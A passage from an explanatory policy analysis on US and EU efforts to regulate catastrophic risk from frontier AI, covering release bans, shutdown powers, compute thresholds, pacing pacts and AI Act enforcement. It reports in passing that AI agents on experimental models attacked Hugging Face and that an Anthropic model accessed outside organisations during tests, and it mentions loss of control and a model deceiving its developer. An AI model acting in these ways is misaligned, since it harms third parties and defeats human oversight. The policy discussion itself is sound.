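Under a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, the developer makes the first decision. It assesses the model, adds safeguards, and holds the model back if the remaining risk is unreasonable. As in a negligence case, the developer must weigh the chance and size of the harm against the burden of avoiding it. But the duty applies before anyone is hurt, so it also binds a company that could never pay for a disaster. The weakness is that the company judges its own product, and officials may discover a bad judgement only after release.

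A government power to stop a model moves the decision to officials. Its value depends on whether an agency's order takes effect at once, with the company able to challenge it afterwards, or whether the agency must persuade a judge first. It also depends on whether the agency must show that a disaster is imminent or only that the risk is serious.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that halting a model for a week costs its developer and users $350 million and is sure to prevent the harm it targets. Halting to prevent a $1 billion cyberattack is worthwhile only if the chance of the attack is above 35 percent, but for a $100 billion epidemic, a chance above 0.35 percent is enough. An agency that must prove imminence probably could not act on a 1 percent chance of the epidemic, even though the halt would prevent an expected $1 billion in harm, nearly three times its cost. Someone who puts that chance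 at zero would count the halt as a $350 million loss.

Shutdown capability means the developer can switch off every copy of a model that it controls. This is probably the least divisive item on the list, because a company also needs it when a product has ordinary failures. However, switching off a model that hospitals rely on could hurt people, and a developer can't switch off copies that others run on their own computers from stolen or published weights.

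Rules for models used only inside the company would cover testing, containment and monitoring before release. Consumers don't use these models, so the ethics camp gains little, and the security camp mainly wants to prevent their theft. For the catastrophe camp, internal use may be the most dangerous stage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, and a company may be using its strongest system, still unknown to outsiders, to build the next one.

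Governments could also limit computing power, since training a frontier model usually takes many specialised chips in large data centres. They could cap the size of a training run or require a licence above some threshold. A licence, unlike an audit, requires approval before the company can proceed. Both tools work only as long as danger rises with the computing power used in training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A licence that applied from 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the three state laws, would not have covered them.

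Agreements to slow development are meant to deal with competition, since each developer may prefer that everyone slow down but refuse to do so alone because its rivals would overtake it. An agreement works only if each company can check that the others are keeping to it, which means giving outside inspectors access to records of training runs and perhaps to the computers themselves. US antitrust law also generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, so the companies might need the government's approval.

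### What California and New York bargained away

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, contained several of these provisions. It would have created a Board of Frontier Models to write guidance and set auditing standards, and it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and Wiener's SB 53 followed a year later. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes both bills and lists what legislators cut from SB 53.

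| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, earlier version | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Checks on customers who rent large computing clusters | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Who can change which developers or models the law covers | The new board | The attorney general | The legislature, with yearly advice from a department |
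| Independent audit | Required | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |

The two bills also penalize different things. Under SB 1047, a developer would have faced penalties if its model killed or injured people, damaged property or posed an imminent risk to public safety. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the first penalty could have reached $100 million. The main fines under SB 53 are for failing to make required disclosures and reports, or for breaking the developer's own framework.

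Newsom's veto message gives little sign that he objected to stopping dangerous models. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe and wanted "severe consequences for bad actors". His complaint was that the bill put strict rules on large models even when they did basic tasks, and left out small models that might be just as dangerous. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* attributes the veto to industry lobbying and pressure from national Democratic leaders. The Center's sister organisation had sponsored SB 1047, so the Center is not a neutral source, but the governor's objection alone would not explain why the release ban disappeared, since he could have asked for the same ban with a different scope.

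More than fifty organisations, including trade unions, privacy campaigners, children's groups and AI safety groups, then registered their support for SB 53, although it included no means of stopping a model. The unions and privacy groups may still have wanted the ban, since supporters of a failed bill often settle for what they can get. Anthropic openly welcomed the ban's removal. Its letter of support praised SB 53 for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

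Legislators then made cuts to SB 53 itself to meet opponents' concerns, and these are harder to assign to one camp. Besides the audits and the higher penalty, they removed the protection for contractors and the duty to report most near misses. Companies would also no longer have to publish risk assessments of models used only internally, and would instead send confidential summaries to the emergency office. The catastrophe camp lost the most from the changes to near-miss reporting and internal risk assessments. But every camp except industry had reasons to want audits, high penalties and protection for contractors.

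New York went through the same process in one step. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It protected contractors as well as employees who reported dangers, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul's amendments replaced most of the text with California's, removed the deployment ban and the whistleblower clause, and cut the fines by 90 percent, as in California.

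When a clause is lost in bargaining, it shows that companies found it burdensome, but several camps may still have wanted it. A stricter test of whether only catastrophe advocates want a provision is whether anyone else tries to restore it. Illinois restored independent audits within a year, and Senator Grassley's federal bill would protect contractors. No state has restored the release ban or required developers to be able to shut their models down.

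Giving up the strongest provisions did not end industry opposition, either. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still opposed the narrowed SB 53 unless legislators amended it again. They said a $1 million fine was excessive for what could be a paperwork error, asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, and thought quarterly summaries were too frequent.

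### A power to stop models finds other backers

Events in the summer of 2026 provided the evidence that Newsom had asked for in his veto message. On 23 July, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and colleagues from both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

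Republican Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar began a more important effort in the Senate. Gold (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that people close to the talks said the senators' bill was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. It would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

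A duty of care usually matters when a victim sues. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a different way to enforce it that senators were considering, in which the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps. That would put the burden of proof on the developer before anything had gone wrong, which no US state does.

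These proposals have backers outside the catastrophe camp partly because their sponsors present them as security measures. Cruz said he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", and Lieu's bill gives the power to the department that handles terrorism. A security official who has never worried about AI escaping human control can still want to halt a model that helps someone build a weapon. Winning this support may narrow the power, because a law written around biological and nuclear weapons might not let officials stop a model that deceives its developer.

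The senators disagreed about who would run the safety tests and how much power the government should have. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, raised concerns about the draft in September (Gold 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*) and published her own framework for catastrophic risks a month later. President Trump was resisting calls for more oversight, though Thune said he was "not really dug in" (Kight 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*).

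Anthropic's part in the talks is the best recent example of bargaining over catastrophe-specific provisions. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill included a power to block a model, so Anthropic accepted that the government should have one. But the Commerce Department would have to prove in federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in California's law, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

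Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, found that the draft made it much harder to block a model than the Act did. It also set no standards for the laboratories' outside evaluators, who could therefore certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called imprecise, but not the test for blocking a model.

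About a week later, unnamed sources told Punchbowl that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic wanted the bill to require companies to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power, according to Newsquawk, which relayed the story. "Ongoing" presumably means that officials could seek to halt models whenever a danger appeared. Anthropic was therefore pressing for a measure that every camp supports and resisting one that the catastrophe camp values most. This rests on anonymous accounts of a private negotiation, but it fits the leaked draft.

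In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It combines the familiar safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks with civil penalties and an emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). In her statement, Maloy stressed clear rules, outside checks and room for Utah to set its own safeguards, and did not mention the emergency power. This suggests that a member may support a stopping power mainly because it comes with measures she wants more.

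California Governor Newsom went further than Congress. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations from a state agency that consulted four outside experts and the emergency office. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified ways to shut down their models, and the state could order them to do so in an emergency. California could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

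Newsom's recommendations bring back the shutdown capability he vetoed two years earlier and extend independent testing to models that companies use only internally. The outside advisers did not come only from the catastrophe camp. They included Alondra Nelson, who directs a laboratory on science, technology and social values. Xavier Becerra, who won the election to succeed Newsom, promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

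None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, but catastrophe advocates are no longer the only ones who want the government to have the power to stop a model. Republicans and Democrats have sponsored versions of this power, and a leading developer has drafted one. They differ on the evidence officials would need. Most of the proposals would let the government act when danger is immediate. That standard suits a cyberattack in progress, but it suits a dangerous model much less well before release, when officials may know only that the model has a 1 percent chance of helping somebody start an epidemic.

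### The coalition letter to the Senate

On 16 September 2026, while the three senators were negotiating, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asks that the government, not the companies, set binding and enforceable safety standards. It also asks that independent evaluators be required to examine advanced models before companies deploy them, internally or to the public, and that Congress leave states free to go further.

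The letter's signatories gave several reasons for thinking transparency was not enough. Companies' commitments to it are voluntary and cover only what the companies choose. Developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Lawmakers and the public could not tell what these models can do, or whether the companies were following best practice or even their own promises. The signatories also argued more generally that technology companies have repeatedly released products that endanger users and so should not write their own rules. Someone who rejects every prediction of catastrophe could still accept this last argument.

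Stronger transparency rules would address some of these complaints, while others require standards. If lawmakers can't see what unreleased models do, they could require companies to tell them, and California already collects confidential summaries. But disclosure alone doesn't force a company to change a plan that is plainly poor. That is the stronger reason for binding standards, and the low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave to companies' published frameworks support it.

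The list of signatories is the best evidence that the demand for standards has spread. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI and Secure AI Project signed, as expected, but about twelve of the twenty organisations work mainly on other problems. They include the consumer groups Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge; Common Cause and Issue One, which campaign on democracy and money in politics; Common Sense Media, which rates media for children; and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. All of them signed the statement that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

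No signatory represents an AI company, a trade union or a defence think tank, although unions had supported SB 53. The coalition also agreed on less than its strongest language suggests. The signatories did not ask for a power to shut models down, a licence, a limit on computing power or a pause. A binding standard should mean that a company can't release a model that fails it, but the signatories left what the standards would contain to whoever writes the rules. A consumer group and a group that fears extinction could easily disagree about that.

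### Proposals to slow development

A week after the letter, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a bill to stop development of the most advanced AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying such a system. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

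The bill covers any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Models already outperform people on many mental tasks, so a court would have to decide how many tasks and which people to use in the comparison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill anyway, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group and a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself.

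Sanders also has economic reasons to challenge the industry. In June he proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to create a public wealth fund. A pause could therefore draw support from people who care more about who profits from AI than about extinction. Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Opponents mainly argue that China would keep developing AI, which is also why the security camp has little reason to support a pause. Sanders replied that the United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated over nuclear weapons.

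Three state lawmakers tried a route that does not need Congress. Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the California, New York and Illinois transparency laws, asked the leading developers to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework together. The framework, which outsiders would verify, would hold back increasingly powerful models until safety research caught up, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. The lawmakers made the appeal as OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" level for cyber abilities on the company's own scale. They evidently did not think the laws they had just passed were enough. However, they could not make the companies agree, and they said a pact would not replace legislation.

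On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something similar, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human ability, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

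They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If a model consistently gives the next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. The measure is appealing because a single number is easy to compare across companies, while a list of dangerous abilities is open to dispute.

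Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures four days later and offered to collaborate, but he thought perplexity was a poor measure. It misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and a limit based on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. A company could use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so the model would become more dangerous while staying within the limit.

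Two leading developers are discussing a pacing agreement, so it is hard to call pacing a demand of outside advocates alone. But so far they have offered only to talk, and Anthropic's conduct in the Senate talks suggests that a company may welcome limits it helps to design but resist an official who can enforce them. A voluntary limit also binds only those who sign it. The leading companies would lose the most by slowing down while others catch up, and would gain the most if everyone stopped, because they would keep their lead.

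### Public worry and organised support

Polls show far more concern about AI than this legislative record suggests. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the polling centre AP-NORC reported that 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compares five surveys with similar results. It includes a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

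These numbers are fair evidence against the claim that voters regard catastrophe as science fiction, but they are much weaker evidence of support for particular provisions. People may think AI is moving too fast because of jobs, their children or the local power supply. In another AP-NORC poll, which Cappelletti cites, 53 percent were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41 percent a year earlier. Someone with that worry might want fewer data centres and have no opinion on whether the Commerce Department should need a court order to block a model. Also, none of these questions asked people to give anything up.

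A legislator also can't tell from public concern who will notice a deleted clause. Both AI companies and advocacy groups sent Senate staff their comments on the draft bill in September, before the public had seen it. If the accounts of the October talks are right, one company's objection was then enough to hold up the bill. The 64 percent would have had to learn that the injunction power was in the draft before they could defend it.

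## How did catastrophe rules enter the EU's rights-focused AI Act?

California, New York and Illinois each wrote a separate law about catastrophic risk. The European Union instead put its rules for the most capable models into the AI Act, a law that deals mostly with ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring and exam grading. Those rules make up Chapter V, and the first draft had no comparable chapter.

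### A law about uses

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal ranked uses of AI by their risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and placed strict duties on high-risk ones, such as sorting job applicants. Chatbots would only have had to tell people they were talking to a machine. The Commission expected high-risk uses to make up no more than 5 to 15 percent of AI applications, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal article on how the rules for models developed.

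The ranking depends on knowing what a system is for. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, explains that the Act judges each system by its "intended purpose", roughly the use its developer has in mind. A hiring tool has an obvious purpose, but a general-purpose model can draft a letter, screen job applications and answer questions about pathogens, and its developer may not know which of these a customer wants. Under the 2021 proposal, a firm that turned the model into a hiring tool would have carried nearly all the duties, while the model's developer would only have had to cooperate with that firm.

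That division of labour is reasonable for discrimination, because the harm depends heavily on how an employer uses the tool. It fails for the harms that advocates of catastrophe rules fear. Nobody seeks approval for a system intended to help make a virus, so a law has no effect in that case unless it binds the model's developer.

### From an exclusion to a separate chapter

National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council, under a presidency that rotates every six months. They and the directly elected Parliament took quite different views of general-purpose models:

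| Date | Who | Duties proposed for developers of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission | Cooperate with firms that build on the model |
| Late 2021 | Council, Slovenian presidency | None, because the draft explicitly excluded these models |
| December 2022 | Council, after French and Czech presidencies | Some of the high-risk duties, with details to follow later |
| June 2023 | Parliament | Find and reduce foreseeable risks from every foundation model |
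| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy | Follow a code of conduct |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Documentation and copyright duties for all, risk duties for the most capable |

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position left a wide gap, since a developer could avoid the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) note in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators. The Parliament was working more slowly than the Council, so it had time to react.

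The European Parliament's June 2023 text covered every foundation model, the usual term then for a general-purpose model. It would have required developers to involve independent experts and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. This was largely the ethics camp's agenda, applied to models instead of products. The list doesn't mention weapons or loss of control, though "health" and "safety" are broad enough to include them.

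Advocates focused on catastrophic risk wanted stricter duties for fewer companies. RCG, a group that works on global catastrophic risks, asked the negotiators to define a class of "frontier models" by training compute, to cover these models even if their developers published the weights, and to set up an independent AI Office. It cited a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues for the definition. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Anderljung led policy work, with first suggesting a computing threshold.

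In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to remove binding rules for models. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reports that they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Developers would publish data sheets with intended uses and the results of bias studies, a European body would draw up guidelines, and companies would have some leeway over sanctions. The three governments argued that the law should regulate how people use AI systems, not the underlying models.

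France and Germany also had national champions to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, blamed Big Tech and its allies among the larger member states. By the group's count, 86 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. The report also noted that Mistral had opened a Brussels lobbying office with a former French digital minister. Industry's access to officials doesn't establish that lobbying changed three governments' minds, and a wish to help their own start-ups would explain the change about as well.

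The three still opposed the Council presidency's compromise in the week before the last round of talks, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. But negotiators settled the matter within the first 22 hours of that round, and Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed.

That is true of the principle, because the duties are binding and carry fines. The three governments did rather well on scope. The Parliament had wanted every foundation-model developer to reduce risks, but the deal required this only of a small top tier. Codes of practice survived as a way for companies to show compliance. At the time, probably only GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had used enough computing power to reach the top tier, so no European company immediately faced its duties.

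CEPS (2023), a Brussels think tank, argued that evidence-based policymaking becomes impossible when negotiators add new provisions in a trilogue, the closed-door talks between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The history of the computing threshold supports this criticism. The idea entered the talks late, and negotiators discussed figures from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ operations, a 100,000-fold range.

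### The systemic-risk tier

The Act places a general-purpose model in the top tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes a model has them if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. For example, a hypothetical developer with 25,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could perform 10¹⁹ operations a second in total. Its training run would pass the EU threshold in under twelve days and the US one in nearly four months.

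The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its number of business users. This partly answers Leicht's objection to rules based on training compute, because a developer with a more efficient algorithm can still end up in the tier. Kaplan's point about Claude models that stay below the American threshold also matters much less under the EU law.

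Article 55 requires developers in the top tier to evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find flaws; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attackers.

The article doesn't mention weapons or loss of control. The Act's definition of systemic risk, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes in full, covers harm to people's health and safety, to their fundamental rights, to public security and to society at large, but the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. That condition suits those most concerned about catastrophe. Bias isn't obviously specific to advanced capabilities, since a small model can discriminate as badly as a large one, whereas only the best models may be able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen.

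Loss of control entered the Act through its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but impose no duties. Recital 110 first lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. It then adds risks identified by "international approaches", including weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, and unintended problems of control.

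Much of that passage repeats, almost word for word, a code of conduct that the G7 governments published in October 2023 under the Hiroshima process. France, Germany and Italy belong to the G7, and their proposal for self-regulation had cited the Hiroshima principles, so they would have had difficulty calling the same list of risks alarmist a few weeks later.

The tier still misses some dangerous models because Chapter V covers only general-purpose ones. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes that the Commission cannot currently place ESM3, a protein-design model, in the tier, even though such a model could make biological weapons easier to develop. The paper attributes this to ambiguous wording in the Act and a narrow reading in the Commission's non-binding guidelines. The Act's rights-based design is probably not the cause, since the three American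 laws, which were written solely to address catastrophic risk, also cover only general-purpose models.

### What the Code of Practice added

Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks but does not specify how, or how far. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote it over about nine months, with comments from roughly 1,000 participants. It has chapters on transparency and copyright, and a Safety and Security chapter that applies only to the top tier.

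A company that signs this last chapter must assess four risks for each model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must define measurable levels of risk in advance, and it may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. No American state requires a company to make that promise. The company still decides what counts as acceptable, so one with lenient standards can approve a risky model, though the AI Office can question its reasoning.

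The code also requires signatories to assign four roles within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its owners, and checking that the whole arrangement works. Stelling and colleagues had found that the median company scored zero for having a dedicated risk officer, so this requirement could change how some companies operate. But the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is mostly about how to interpret this one measure, which suggests that companies have had trouble working out what it requires.

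The ethics camp lost ground as the code was drafted. Early drafts of the code included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider, and civil-rights groups protested. Under the final code, a company must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but it can conclude that there are none. The drafters could fairly argue that the Act's high-risk rules and EU equality law already dealt with discrimination, but that argument became weaker a year later, when the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

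The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) still lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the code's four risks.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers catastrophic risk, and called the copyright rules overreach. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called a draft "regulatory overreach", and Meta later said the final text created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that they do.

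### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models and order a company to reduce a risk. The Commission can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

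The Commission can also take AI models off the market. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls this the strongest tool in the Act and notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned it in connection with particular incidents. Europe therefore already has a version of the power that the US Congress debated throughout the autumn.

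So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice. On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers in the top tier, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests also covered copyright, Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Enforcing Chapter V serves authors and publishers as well as people who fear catastrophe.

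The summer's break-ins gave the AI Office its first hard case. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act, whereas California's law probably did not require a report. An Anthropic model had meanwhile gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

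In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

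The companies have a serious defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both sets of break-ins happened during tests. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that some legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend to such incidents. The Commission's best reply may be that Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. On that reading, a company with a model already on the market must also manage the dangers of testing the next one. Under a narrower reading, the tier would do little about unreleased models.

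Few officials do this work. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, and over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

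Pour Demain and The Future Society, among others, have since written to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check for itself what companies claim about computing power and test results. At its current size, the AI Office would probably struggle to do that for more than a few models at a time.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

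In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act as part of a package to simplify digital laws. The AI part, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. It changed the timetable very unevenly:

| Rules | Original start | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
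| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including the top tier | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | No change |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |

The EU thus postponed much of the law's original core by twelve to sixteen months but kept the chapter on models on schedule. Some organisations must assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. That duty also begins only in December 2027, and in November 2026 the Commission was still collecting comments on the assessment form.

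Campaigners saw the influence of large technology companies in the Digital Omnibus proposals. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026) summarises an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that compared the proposals with the companies' demands. But if lobbying by the biggest firms fully explained the proposals, those firms would presumably have targeted Chapter V first, since it applies mainly to them.

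Whether the rules were ready probably matters more. The Commission linked the delay for high-risk systems to unfinished technical standards, which European standards bodies had to write in detail for thousands of different products. Developers of general-purpose models already had a code to follow, because a small group of experts had been able to write one for a handful of companies.

The Omnibus also made the AI Office solely responsible for overseeing AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* notes that national authorities keep some areas, including law enforcement, border control and financial institutions. Ethics groups may benefit from having one strong regulator for the largest chatbots, but that office must now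 divide its attention between consumer complaints and weapons risks.

### Would the catastrophe rules have passed alone?

A separate bill on dangerous models would have struggled to pass in 2023. Most EU laws need the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have about 47 percent between them, so they could have blocked the bill with any fourth country. Because the rules for models were part of the AI Act, the three governments could block them only by bringing down a law that had taken more than two years to negotiate. In February 2024 all 27 governments endorsed the whole Act, and the Parliament passed it a month later by 523 votes to 46. The Commission had proposed the liability directive separately, and withdrew it before it reached a vote.

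American experience partly points the other way, since three states passed laws that deal only with catastrophe. But negotiators had first removed the release bans from the California and New York bills, and the EU's rules carry much larger fines and include a power to withdraw a model. The comparison is imperfect, because the EU regulates products more strictly than the United States in most areas, with or without a coalition.

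The Parliament also wanted duties for model developers for its own reasons, and the public excitement about ChatGPT made them urgent, as Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* recounts. Catastrophe advocates then supplied the computing threshold and much of the detail. They would probably have had nothing to attach their ideas to without the Parliament's demand. The Parliament might still have won some binding rules for models without them, but with less emphasis on weapons and loss of control.

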